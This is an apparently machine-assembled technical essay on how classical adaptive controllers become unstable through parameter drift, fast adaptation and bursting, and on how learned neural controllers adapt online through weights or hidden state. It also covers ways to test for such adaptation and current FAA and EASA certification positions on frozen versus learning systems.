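# Which Learned Controllers Adapt Online, and Where the Comparison with Adaptive Control Breaks Down

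## How do classical adaptive controllers work, and how do they become unstable?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that studies controllers that change their own settings while they run. An adaptive controller starts with settings chosen by an engineer, as an ordinary controller does, but revises them using its measurements instead of keeping them fixed. This helps when the engineer does not know the machine well, or when the machine changes with wear, load or speed. Flight motivated the early work, because an aircraft responds to its controls very differently across its operating range, and one group of settings works for only a small part of that range. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) follows the field from the autopilots of the 1950s to ship steering, cement mills, paper machines and chemical reactors.

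Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s found that a self-adjusting controller could behave well for a long time, drift without any visible sign, and then oscillate or fail outright. Annaswamy and Fradkov raise a similar concern about a neural network that has learned to control a machine under one set of conditions and keeps controlling it after the machine changes in an unanticipated way. They expect this combination to be highly prone to bursting, a sudden oscillation after a long quiet period, and describe its analysis as an open problem. Whether they are right depends on what, if anything, the network changes while it runs. The classical failures are well understood, and most can be described with an equation or two.

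### The loop and the law that adjusts it

The machine or process under control is the *plant*. A controller measures the plant's output, compares it with the value the operator wants (the reference, or set point) and applies an input. Because the input changes the output and the output determines the next input, the plant and controller form a *closed loop*. In the simplest controllers, the input is the error (the difference between the reference and the output) multiplied by a number, the *gain*. Up to a point, a larger gain makes the correction stronger and the remaining error smaller. But every real plant responds with some delay, so a controller with a very large gain is still applying a correction when the output has already returned to the reference. The output overshoots, the controller corrects in the opposite direction, and the output overshoots again. If each swing is larger than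 the last, the loop is unstable.

An *adaptive law* is an explicit rule that uses measured signals to change the controller's parameters, such as its gain. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes direct adaptive control, in which the law updates the controller's parameters, from indirect adaptive control, in which the law estimates the plant's parameters and those estimates determine a new controller.

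Model-reference adaptive control is a widely used direct scheme. The engineer specifies a reference model, a simple, well-behaved system whose response the plant should copy, and the adaptation law adjusts the gains to shrink the difference between the two outputs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a simulated system that resembles a robot joint. At time 50, the damping falls by a factor of a hundred, leaving the system barely damped. The gains quickly move to new values, and the output keeps following the reference.

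The mathematics behind such a scheme guarantees that the error goes to zero, but not that the gains reach their correct values. Vernade and colleagues point out that many adaptive laws regulate well while extracting only as much information about the plant as the task requires. Needing so little information is an achievement, but it also causes much of the trouble.

An adaptive control system involves three time scales. The feedback loop recovers from a disturbance in, say, a second, adaptation changes the gains over minutes, and the plant changes over hours or years as parts wear or the load varies. Much of the intuition behind adaptive control assumes that these time scales are well separated, so the gains are practically constant while the loop recovers, and the plant is practically constant while the gains adjust.

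### A gain that cannot stop growing

Take a plant with output y, which the controller should hold at zero, and a controller with a single adjustable gain k:

dy/dt = y + u + 1,  u = −ky,  dk/dt = y²

Without control (u = 0), any deviation doubles about every 0.7 seconds. The added 1 is a constant disturbance, like a steady wind, that the designer left out of the calculation. The designer also doesn't know the plant's growth rate, and so doesn't know how large the gain k has to be. The adaptive law in the last equation therefore raises k for as long as there is any error.

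Without the disturbance, the controller works. To prove this, define V = ½y² + ½(k − 2)², which measures the error y and the distance of the gain k from a safe value, here 2. Differentiating V and substituting the equations gives dV/dt = −y². V therefore never increases, so y and k stay bounded, and the error goes to zero. V is called a *Lyapunov function*, and the stability proofs of the 1970s rely on such functions.

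With the disturbance added back, the same calculation gives dV/dt = −y² + y, which is positive whenever y is between 0 and 1. So the guarantee no longer holds in that range, where the controller is doing well.

What happens instead is easy to follow. Once k is above 1, the output settles close to the value at which dy/dt vanishes, which is 1/(k − 1). That value is small for a large gain but never zero. The law therefore keeps raising k, at a rate of 1/(k − 1)², and solving for k gives approximately

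k ≈ 1 + (3t)^(1/3),  y ≈ 1/(3t)^(1/3)

The gain grows roughly as the cube root of time. It is about 4.1 after ten seconds, 7.7 after a hundred and 15.4 after a thousand, while the error falls from 0.32 to 0.15 to 0.07. An operator watching only the output would see steady improvement.

In theory this could go on forever. But the real loop might also contain two lags of 0.1 seconds each, perhaps in the amplifier and the actuator. Lags, delays and vibrations that the design leaves out are called *unmodelled dynamics*, and every physical plant has some. For a fixed gain, the loop now has the characteristic equation (s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0, and the standard algebraic test shows that it is stable only if k is between 1 and 16.2. The gain passes 16.2 after about 1,170 seconds (just under twenty minutes), according to the cube-root formula. The output then begins to swing with a period of about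 0.7 seconds. The swings increase y², which makes the law raise the gain faster. Because the law can never lower the gain, the loop cannot become stable again.

A smaller disturbance delays the instability but does not prevent it. The time to instability is about 1,170/d² seconds for a disturbance of size d, so a disturbance of 0.1 causes instability after about 32 hours, too late to be detected in an acceptance test that lasts one afternoon.

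This slow movement of the adapted parameters, driven by noise or disturbance instead of information about the plant, is called *parameter drift*. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2024) uses almost the same example for teaching, with a sinusoidal disturbance instead of a constant one, and the gain again grows without limit. Karafyllis and Krstic remark that the adapted quantity does not estimate the plant's unknown parameter and acts more or less as a controller gain that can only increase. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe drift as wind-up. An adaptive law is an integrator, so it adds up a signal over time, and if that signal has a persistent component that adaptation cannot remove, the sum grows without limit.

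### Adaptation that is too fast for the loop

The oldest failure is that of the MIT rule, which can become unstable even without disturbances or unmodelled dynamics. Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the rule in 1958. It applies gradient descent while the machine runs, changing each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error, at a speed proportional to the error and to the error's sensitivity to that parameter. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon found it could produce instability, especially when there was a substantial lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005), a review written to explain why practitioners had good reason to distrust the technology, opens with the rule's unpredictable failure.

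The unpredictability is less mysterious in a small example. Let the plant consist of two one-second lags and a gain that the designer does not know. The controller multiplies the command r by an adjustable number c, and the reference model has the same two lags with a gain of 1. If the plant's gain happens to be 1 as well, the correct setting is c = 1. The MIT rule reads

dc/dt = −g (y − yₘ) yₘ

where yₘ is the output of the reference model and g sets the speed of adaptation. With a constant command R, yₘ settles at R, and the error is R(c − 1) after its passage through the two lags. The rule and the lags thus form a second feedback loop, wrapped around the first, with an effective gain of gR². The stability test for this outer loop is gR² < 2.

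With g = 0.1, a command of 1 gives 0.1, which is well within the safe range. If the pilot raises the command to 5, the value becomes 2.5 and c oscillates with growing swings, even though the controller and the plant are unchanged. Because the command is squared, a rule that passed every test with gentle manoeuvres can fail on a vigorous one. The oscillation has a period of about six seconds, which is similar to the plant's own response time, so adaptation and the control loop are now acting on similar time scales.

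Adapting slowly fixes the problem in this example, but not in general. In the earlier example, the gain was drifting very slowly when it crossed its limit. Slow adaptation can also fail when signals vary at the wrong frequencies.

### Bursting

In the drift example, a single parameter drifted in one direction. With two or more parameters, the controller can run quietly, oscillate violently for a short time, recover on its own, and later do it again. This is called *bursting*. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace observations of it back to 1977 and explain it with an example that Brian Anderson published in 1985.

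The plant is about as simple as a plant can be. At each time step n its output obeys

yₙ₊₁ = a yₙ + b uₙ

with both a and b unknown. The controller has two adjustable parameters, θ₁ on the measured output and θ₂ on the set point, and the set point is a constant 1, so that uₙ = −θ₁yₙ + θ₂. Substituting gives the closed loop

yₙ₊₁ = (a − bθ₁) yₙ + bθ₂

If the output stays at its target of 1, then (a − bθ₁) + bθ₂ = 1. This is one equation in two unknowns, so every pair (θ₁, θ₂) on a line holds the output at exactly 1, and measurements can't distinguish between these pairs while nothing changes.

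For example, let a = 0.5 and b = 1, so the line is θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5. At the correct values, (0.5, 1), the factor a − bθ₁ is 0 and the loop removes any disturbance in one step. At (1.4, 1.9), the factor is −0.9. The output still rests at 1 with no error, but a small disturbance now makes it alternate above and below the target, and the deviation shrinks by only a tenth per step. At (1.6, 2.1), the factor is −1.1 and any disturbance grows with each step.

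A burst develops while the output is quiet. A quiet output carries no information about where the estimates are on the line, so small disturbances push them back and forth along it and nothing corrects the drift. Eventually θ₁ comes close to 1.5, where the factor is −1, and the next disturbance sets off a strong oscillation. The input and output now vary enough to determine both parameters, so the adaptive law moves the estimates back to a safe point on the line and the oscillation stops. Without that variation, the estimates start to drift again.

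Engineers call the missing condition *persistent excitation*, which means that the signals vary enough, for long enough, to determine every adapted parameter. Formally, if φ is the vector of signals that multiply the parameters, the sum of φφᵀ over every window of some fixed length must be at least α times the identity matrix, for some positive α. Every window then contains data about every direction in parameter space. In Anderson's example, φ is the constant vector (−1, 1), so the sum has a zero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector points along the line.

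*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (1997) derives lower limits on the worst long-run error that bursts can cause. If nothing constrains the input, arbitrarily small disturbances or slow changes in the plant are enough to cause errors this large. The limits grow in proportion to the range of parameter values the designer considers possible, so a controller designed for a wider variety of plants can produce larger bursts.

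### Information at the wrong frequencies

The signals in the loop must vary, and they must do so at frequencies where the model is roughly right. Suppose a slowly adapting law corrects a parameter in proportion to the product of the error and some signal in the loop, and both are sinusoids of the same frequency, with the error lagging by an angle φ. The average of the product is proportional to cos φ, so the average correction has the right sign only if the lag is below 90 degrees. Above 90 degrees, the parameter moves away from its correct value, and slower adaptation only delays this.

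The stability proofs of the time excluded this by assuming that a certain transfer function was "strictly positive real", which implies that its lag stays below 90 degrees at every frequency. A single small lag in an amplifier is enough to violate this condition at some high frequency. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) made this point about small "parasitic" time constants and identified the instability of slow adaptation as a new phenomenon.

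The best-known demonstration came from a group at MIT. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a plant that looks to its designer like a one-second lag with a gain of 2. The actual plant had an additional well-damped, fast component:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller had two adaptive gains, k_r on the reference and k_y on the measured output. They started at 1.14 and −0.65, where the loop was stable. With constant gains, the loop is stable for k_y down to about −17. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags its input by 180 degrees and so moves opposite to it, which never happens in a simple lag with positive gain.

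| Reference | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within a 20-second run |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within a run of about 70 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, k_y drifts, instability sets in after several hundred seconds |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | output rests for a long time with a steady error, k_y drifts, then instability |
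| 2.0, with a less damped fast component in the plant | 0.1 sin 8t | slower drift, but instability after about as long as with the disturbance of 0.5 |

Rohrs and colleagues attributed the instability to the structure of the adaptive law, which multiplies the error by a signal from the loop, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the signal again. If the error and the signal contain sinusoids of the same frequency, their product generally has a constant part, whose integral grows without bound. A bounded error can therefore produce an unbounded correction, which is why they described the operator as having "infinite gain". They also found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, as in the scalar example. They were most troubled by the runs with a constant reference, where none of the systems they analysed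 could stop the drift at any disturbance frequency they tried.

The thesis behind the simulations, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982), concluded that none of the algorithms it considered could be used with confidence in a practical design, because instability would set in with high probability. The journal version limits this conclusion to the algorithms as their inventors had published them, and says that sufficient excitation at low frequencies might overcome some of the problems.

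In a one-page commentary printed directly after the article, Åström accepts the simulations but disputes the diagnosis. He argues that a constant reference provides enough excitation to determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two, so the parameters could end up anywhere on a curve and disturbances would move them along it. A sinusoidal reference determines two parameters, and unmodelled dynamics then do no harm if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude large enough. Where a designer cannot choose the reference, Åström suggests monitoring the excitation and either adding a test signal or switching adaptation off when the data are poor. He summarizes this as a common-sense rule, "don't fit a model to bad data." Twenty years later, Anderson included the case among the failures that can be explained, describing it as a counterexample meant to disqualify all adaptive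 algorithms. On this reading, the simulations combine too little excitation with excitation at frequencies where the model is wrong, and so do not discredit adaptation in general.

The reply seems right about the mechanism, since the table shows that the system stayed stable with a reference at 8 radians per second but became unstable at 16.1. It is less useful to an engineer who has to hold a constant set point, cannot control the disturbances and may not be free to excite the plant. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) later gave that engineer a more useful answer, which also rules out the sweeping version of the thesis. It proves that if the adaptive law confines its parameters to a bounded region, all signals stay bounded whatever the reference, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs plant.

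Current theory sets similar conditions. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad family of plants as long as the unmodelled part stays below a fixed threshold. It also remarks that when a neural network models the plant, a deeper or wider network may leave less unmodelled but can also lower the threshold, so a better fit does not necessarily make the system safer.

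### The standard remedies and their costs

Most remedies modify the adaptive law, and the drifting gain is a convenient place to see what each of them costs.

A *dead zone* switches adaptation off while the error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the gain in the example stops at 6 and the error stays at 0.2. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends the method when the engineer can assume a hard bound on the disturbance. The bound is needed because, with the same threshold, any disturbance above about 3 drives the gain past 16.2 before the error falls enough to stop adaptation.

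*Leakage* adds a term that pulls the parameter back towards a chosen value, usually zero. With dk/dt = y² − 0.01k, the gain settles near 5.3, far below the limit of 16.2, but an error of about 0.23 remains. Even if the disturbance disappears, the leaky law leaves an error of 0.1, whereas the original law drives the error to zero. Karafyllis and Krstic show that this remaining error depends on the plant's unknown parameter, so the designer cannot calculate it in advance.

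The leak can itself cause a burst. If the undisturbed example starts at k = 5, the leak takes the gain below 1 in under three minutes. The loop becomes unstable, and the error eventually jumps from almost nothing to about 1 before the law restores the gain. *Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that leakage is the same term that machine learning obtains from L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It analyses a version that leaks only when the estimate leaves a region known to contain the true value. This avoids the bias inside that region but requires knowing the region. Newer designs combine a dead zone with an update rate that falls as the gain grows. According to Vernade and colleagues, these designs can make the remaining error arbitrarily small even when the plant's parameters are very uncertain.

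*Projection* sets a hard boundary that the parameters may not cross. In the example, where the limit is 16.2, a ceiling of 10 leaves a comfortable margin and an error of 0.11, while a ceiling of 20 gives no protection. The designer can't tell this from the model, because it omits the lags that determine the limit. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that no well-defined procedure exists for choosing the bound. It suggests, among other things, running several experiments without projection and watching how far the parameters move.

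*Normalisation* divides each update by a measure of signal size, so that a large signal cannot cause a violent correction. In the MIT rule, dividing by 1 + yₘ² changes the effective gain from gR² to gR²/(1 + R²), which never exceeds g. With g = 0.1, the rule is then stable for commands of any size. However, normalisation slows adaptation when signals are large, which is often when the controller most needs to adapt. It also barely helps against drift, because drift happens while signals are small. In the scalar example, dividing the update by 1 + y² delays the instability only from about 1,170 seconds to about 1,186.

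*Persistent excitation* keeps the adaptive law unchanged and improves the data it learns from. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1986 theorem under which all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. In some systems that fall below this level, the parameters grow to infinity. The method requires a law that can correct in both directions, so it can't help the scalar example, where the law can only raise the gain and a test signal would raise it faster. The drawback is that someone has to disturb the plant. *Physical AI* observes that a robot holding a constant pose may regulate perfectly while learning almost nothing about how its joints load one another. Moving the robot deliberately to find out can conflict with the task, comfort or safety.

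More recent work tries to use only the excitation that the task supplies. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) splits the parameter error into a part that the data determine and a part that they do not. It proves that the state and the determined part converge exponentially to zero, while the undetermined part does not change.

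## What makes a learned controller adaptive, and how can one test for it?

The classical failures arise from a stored number, such as a gain, that the controller keeps revising from its own measurements. Some neural networks adapt to a new plant without changing their weights, which are the strengths of their connections. The same adaptive law can also be programmed so that the weights change or so that they stay fixed. Checking whether the weights change in service is therefore the wrong way to tell whether a learned controller could fail as the classical ones did.

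### Adaptive controllers as fixed dynamic systems

The drifting gain of the scalar example shows why. On a computer that takes a measurement every Δ seconds, its law reads

uₜ = −kₜyₜ,  kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + Δyₜ²

These two formulas never change, and k, which an engineer would call an adapted parameter, is a number that the program carries from one step to the next. A small recurrent network could reproduce this adaptive controller exactly, including the drift. One unit holds k and feeds it back to itself with weight 1, another squares the measurement and adds the result to k with weight Δ, and a third multiplies k by the measurement. The network's weights are constant, and k is its hidden state.

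Polderman (1989), in *Adaptive control & identification*, describes this law both as one fixed, nonlinear controller that stabilises a whole class of plants and as a family of simple linear controllers with a mechanism that picks one of them. Polderman thinks the second view better reflects the word "adaptive", but the equations are the same in both.

A parameter usually differs from other stored numbers in how fast it changes. Åström makes this point in *Adaptive Control*, a 1985 seminar paper with the same main title as the later textbook. An ordinary adaptive controller treats fast-changing numbers as the state of the plant and those assumed to vary slowly as parameters. The theoretically optimal controller makes no such distinction. It consists of a function that the designer can compute in advance and a memory, the "hyperstate", that holds the probability distribution of everything uncertain.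 Only the memory changes during operation.

Åström's example is a plant with an unknown gain b:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + buₜ + noise

The memory holds the output y, the current estimate m of the gain, and the standard deviation s of that estimate. If the controller looks only one step ahead, the best action is

u = −my/(m² + s²)

With y = 1 and m = 1, the action is −0.99 when s is 0.1 and −0.5 when s is 1. The formula is fixed, but the same measurement leads to a different action because the memory differs. A version that looks further ahead also deliberately disturbs the plant when the estimate is poor. In Åström's simulation, this version controlled the plant with little difficulty, even though the plant's gain varied by a factor of ten and changed sign halfway through.

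If a fixed formula with a memory can be adaptive, the definition has to exclude controllers that merely react. Watt's governor responds to changing conditions by closing a steam engine's valve when the engine runs too fast, but Polderman does not count it as adaptive because it may work for only one engine. Handling many plants does not make a controller adaptive either, since a constant gain also stabilises a range of plants. Polderman admits that it is very difficult to formally distinguish robust controllers from adaptive ones.

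Under a more practical definition, a controller is adaptive over some range of plants if measurements made in service change something it stores, and if it then controls the current plant better than it would with its initial stored value. The integral term in an ordinary industrial controller is a borderline case. It adds up past errors until the sum cancels a constant disturbance, and an adaptive law that estimates only a constant disturbance can have exactly the same equations. Whether to call that adaptation is a matter of taste. Cases are more interesting when the stored value changes how the controller responds to a given error, instead of only adding an offset.

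### Five kinds of learned controller

A general form covers all of them:

uₜ = π(θₜ, hₜ, oₜ)
hₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, hₜ, oₜ, uₜ)
θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ, hₜ, oₜ, uₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation, uₜ the action, hₜ the memory, and θₜ the weights and any other adjustable parameters. The rules π, F and G stay fixed. Any reward signal that G uses counts as part of the observation, and any batch of past data counts as part of the memory.

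A *frozen policy* has a constant θ and no useful h. A *history-conditioned controller* also has a constant θ, but h changes at every step and affects the action. Recent examples include RAPTOR for drones and LocoFormer for walking robots. An *adaptive layer* splits θ into a large part that stays fixed and a small part that an adaptive law updates. In a *continual learner*, G is a training algorithm that keeps changing the network's weights, typically by gradient descent. In a *periodically retrained policy*, θ changes only when engineers release a new version.

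| Kind | What it stores | How fast that changes in service | Is it bounded? | What a reset erases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Weights from training | Not at all | Yes, it is constant | Nothing |
| History-conditioned controller | A hidden state or a window of recent data, sometimes an archive of earlier runs | Every control step | Usually; an archive can grow without limit | What it inferred about this plant, but not its ability to infer it again |
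| Adaptive layer | A few parameters on top of a frozen policy | Usually every control step, at a rate the designer sets | Only if the adaptive law enforces a limit, for example by projection | The correction; the frozen policy remains |
| Continual learner | Many or all weights, the optimiser's running averages, often past data | From every step to every few minutes | Not by default | Everything learned in service, provided the engineer restores the old weights as well as clearing the memory |
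| Periodically retrained policy | One set of weights per release, and the logs used for training | Not at all between releases | Constant between releases; successive releases can move any distance | A restart erases nothing; a rollback restores the previous release |

The third and fourth columns matter most for the comparison with classical adaptive control. A fixed number cannot drift, and one with a known range can drift only within that range, but neither property makes the loop safe. The gain in the scalar example caused instability long before it reached an extreme value, and a bounded hidden state may still contain settings that are wrong for the plant.

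The last row also resembles a method from classical control. Åström describes auto-tuners that make the plant oscillate, calculate gains from the period and size of the oscillation, and then keep those gains fixed while the controller runs. An operator decides when to tune again, so adaptation happens over months and the adaptation loop includes a person.

The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also sorts adaptation by where the information is kept. It distinguishes context that someone supplies (such as a demonstration), recurrent state, episodes retrieved from an archive, "fast weights" that change during a task while the rest of the network stays fixed, and updated weights that persist into later tasks. The first three change no weights, so they are forms of history-conditioned control. The survey's scheme is more detailed than the table for robots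 that people teach by example, but less detailed for control loops, because it has no separate category for a small correction with its own adaptive law.

Huang and colleagues also observe that where a controller stores information and how long it keeps it are independent choices. An archive can survive a restart without any training, while a robot may discard its updated weights at the end of a task. Knowing whether information is stored in memory or in weights is therefore little help in predicting how long it will last. The distinction itself can blur with fast weights, where a matrix that the controller updates at every step can be described as either rapidly changing weights or a large hidden state. The matrix's rate of change, its limits and what happens to it on a restart are the same under either description.

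### Networks that learned without changing their weights

Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights. Their theorem covered most of the networks and algorithms then in use, and they demonstrated it by converting a network trained by backpropagation (the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the error) into one with fixed weights. In *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, Cotter and Conwell (1991) restated the result in terms of dynamic systems, where a learning algorithm is equivalent to a nonlinear system whose differential equations have fixed coefficients.

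A single connection with weight w, input x and output wx illustrates the conversion. A learning rule calculates the new w from the old w, the input and the error. Since networks can approximate such functions, a second, small network can compute the rule, and a feedback connection can return its output as the "old w" for the next step. A unit that multiplies w by x then replaces the original connection, so w is now a signal instead of a weight. The remaining weights encode the learning rule, and the signal in the feedback loop encodes what the network has learned.

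This proves that such networks exist, but not that training would find them. Some of the evidence that it could came from control engineering. At the Ford Research Laboratory, Feldkamp and Puskorius had already trained one recurrent network to predict 13 different time series, and it resumed good predictions soon after a switch from one series to another. Their 1997 paper *Fixed-Weight Controller for Multiple Systems* turned to three unrelated plants. Without control, one settles at a value that depends on where it started, another oscillates almost periodically, and the third is chaotic. A single network with 14 recurrent units had to bring all three to rest, with no signal to identify the plant.

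The network was trained on all the plants at once, so each weight change was a compromise between them. In testing, the plant was switched without a reset, and the new plant was later moved to a random state. The network stabilised each plant after both events, though its transients were somewhat more complicated than those of controllers trained for one plant.

The most informative version gave each plant a different constant bias. At rest, all three plants then produce nearly the same measurements, but each needs a different steady input to stay there. Feldkamp and Puskorius infer that a network without feedback connections, working from a finite number of past outputs, probably could not solve the problem. This is good evidence that the controller used its memory, but weaker evidence for adaptation in the stricter sense, because integral action also supplies different steady inputs for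 different biases, and they did not compare the controller with a memoryless network on the unbiased plants. They declined to call the controller either robust or adaptive, and presented its ability as an experimental result that deserved serious analysis.

Five years later, the Ford group was more willing to call such behaviour "adaptive". In *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN*, Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002) argued that it is a natural consequence of prior training. Åström's optimal controller suggests why. If a network is trained for good average performance on many plants without being given the identity of the one it is controlling, the best solution generally depends on the history of measurements, and a recurrent network can represent such a solution.

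Outside the field of control, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, trained recurrent networks to learn functions from examples. One network was trained to learn any of the 16 logical functions of two inputs. At each step, it received two new inputs and the correct output for the previous pair. Its weights stayed fixed after training, but its error still fell within about ten examples after each jump caused by a change of function. A larger network learned two-variable quadratic functions from about 30 examples.

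Only the long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded fully among the architectures Younger and colleagues tried. They attribute this to two features of its memory cells: a loop that returns the stored value with a weight of 1, and gates that control when new information can enter. The loop adds each input to the stored value, so it is an integrator, like an adaptive law, except that training determines when it integrates.

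Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and Without Adaptive Synapses*, directly compared the two ways of storing information by evolving some recurrent networks with fixed connections and others with local rules that changed the connections during operation. To their surprise, the networks with fixed connections could be more effective. This refutes the intuition that a task with changing conditions requires changing weights, but it does not show that hidden states are better in general, since good rules for changing connections may be harder to evolve. The idea that behaviour can adapt without changing weights remains current in neuroscience. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (Capone and Falorsi, 2026) begins from the observation that people and animals can change their behaviour extremely quickly after an error or a spoken instruction.

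*Dynamical learning of dynamics* objects that much of the early work kept supplying the target during testing, because the networks might otherwise have unlearned what they had just learned. This is a serious limitation for a network that should recall a pattern on its own. It matters less in a control loop, where the reference and the measured output are normally available at all times. But a network whose memory needs constant refreshing may behave differently when a sensor fails, or when the plant varies so little that its measurements contain almost no information.

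### Practical tests

The easiest test is to compare the weights before and after a run. If they differ, something in the controller is still learning, although the change may be useless or harmful. If they are identical, the controller is not a continual learner, but it could still adapt through its history. The comparison should cover every stored number, not only the network weights, because some training software rescales observations using running averages. If an engineer leaves these updating in service, a supposedly frozen policy changes slowly with its data.

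A more direct test is to change one property of the plant, such as its mass or damping, and plot the recovery, but this can mislead because a good frozen policy also recovers. Suppose the plant is yₙ₊₁ = ayₙ + uₙ and the controller is fixed at uₙ = −0.5yₙ. For a = 0.5, a disturbance disappears in one step. If a rises to 1.2, each deviation is 0.7 times the one before, and a disturbance of 1 falls below 0.1 after seven steps. The plot shows a jump and a smooth return to zero, although the controller has not adapted.

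Applying the same disturbance twice distinguishes a constant controller from an adaptive one. The constant controller needs seven steps again. Without noise, an adaptive controller can calculate a from two successive outputs and the input between them, so its response improves from 1, 0.7, 0 the first time to 1, 0 the second. This improvement is the evidence of adaptation. The test should also vary the size of the change, because the constant controller fails once a exceeds 1.5, while the adaptive one can keep working.

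Erasing the memory in the middle of a run tests whether the controller depends on what it has stored. Huang and colleagues match the intervention to where the memory is stored: withholding the supplied context, clearing the recurrent state, blocking retrieval from the archive, or restoring the weights from before the adaptation. In a control loop, the timing of the erasure also matters. If the adaptive controller above is at rest, erasing its estimate has no visible effect, because the gain multiplies an output of zero. The tester has to disturb the plant immediately afterwards, before the controller can relearn the value.

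A controller that fails after its memory is erased may have lost information about the plant, or the erasure may have put the network into a state it never met in training. Such unfamiliar states can matter a great deal. When Feldkamp and Puskorius repeated their training without starting the controller's memory from random values, they found combinations of controller and plant states from which the chaotic plant did not stabilise. A fairer test replaces the memory with one recorded from the same controller on a different plant. That memory is at least plausible, and if the controller then acts for a while as though it were running the other plant, its memory does contain plant-specific information.

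A tester may even be able to read a plant parameter, such as mass, from the hidden state. The tester runs the controller on many plants of known mass, records the hidden states, fits a simple formula that predicts the mass from them, and checks the formula on new runs. Younger and colleagues found codes of this kind by inspection. The memory cells of the network for logical functions held a four-digit binary code that distinguished the 16 functions, and another network, trained on functions with three continuous parameters, stored three continuous values.

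A successful reading shows that the information is present, but not that the controller uses it. The mass may also be recoverable from the current observations, so the tester needs to fit the same formula to them for comparison. A controller can also work well when the reading fails. Polderman gives the example of a plant yₙ₊₁ = ayₙ + buₙ, where (a, b) is either (1, 1) or (2, 2). The action uₙ = −yₙ brings the output to zero in both cases and keeps it there, so the plant can't be identified from the output. A network doesn't need to store distinctions that don't affect its task, just as the classical laws can regulate well without finding the true parameters.

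None of these tests detects slow drift. To detect it, the tester runs the controller with realistic noise but no disturbances for a minute, ten minutes, then several hours, and applies the same disturbance at the end of each run. If the response gets worse as the quiet period gets longer, something stored in the controller has probably drifted, and a record of its memory during the run can show what. Detecting rare failures takes a lot of data. Feldkamp and Puskorius tested each plant from 100 random starts for a million steps at a time. With noise, the chaotic plant made a brief, large excursion about once every 12,500 steps and then recovered. If these excursions occur at random, a test of 1,000 steps would miss them about 92 per cent of the time. The excursions resemble bursts, but the published results do not show whether the controller's memory had drifted beforehand or whether an unlucky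 run of noise was enough to cause them.

A larger disturbance can shorten the test. In the scalar example, a disturbance ten times larger causes the instability a hundred times sooner. The shorter test is valid only if the larger disturbance triggers the same mechanism as the smaller one. With a dead zone in the adaptive law, a small disturbance may cause no drift, and the larger one would then produce a failure that could never happen in service.

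## Which controllers in service are frozen, and how do frozen policies fail?

The clearest answer on which controllers are frozen comes from aviation, where regulators must approve new flight systems and have had to consider whether those systems may change in flight. The European regulator proposes to forbid such changes in safety-related systems, and its US counterpart treats them as an unsolved research problem. For now, a learned controller needs fixed weights to have a realistic path to certification.

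### What the rules allow

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once it operates, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA first released the roadmap in August 2024 (FAA, 2024). Aviation standards already include one product of offline learning. The newest collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, uses risk models that its designers developed through machine learning.

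The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers will need new methods to show compliance. The manufacturer may record data in service and train a new version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. Learning AI has no fixed version to approve, so assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA warns that such systems may adapt in ways that degrade their performance, and suggests that they may need new regulations, active monitoring or repeated certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning in general with confidence.

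The FAA's definitions don't clearly classify a network that adapts through its hidden state. The FAA describes learned AI as a fixed and deterministic algorithm, which fits such a network because its weights never change. But in a footnote, the FAA classifies an algorithm by whether it "adapts in the operational environment", which this network does. A manufacturer could argue for either class, but only one has a workable approval process.

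The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is stricter. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that it does not currently permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Systems must learn offline, and new versions must go through a controlled, documented process. These rules are still developing. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, written in response to the EU AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal will connect the rules to existing aviation law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains. EASA's draft guidance now also covers reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error against a reward. This is compatible with a ban on online learning because the training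 can stop before the controller enters service.

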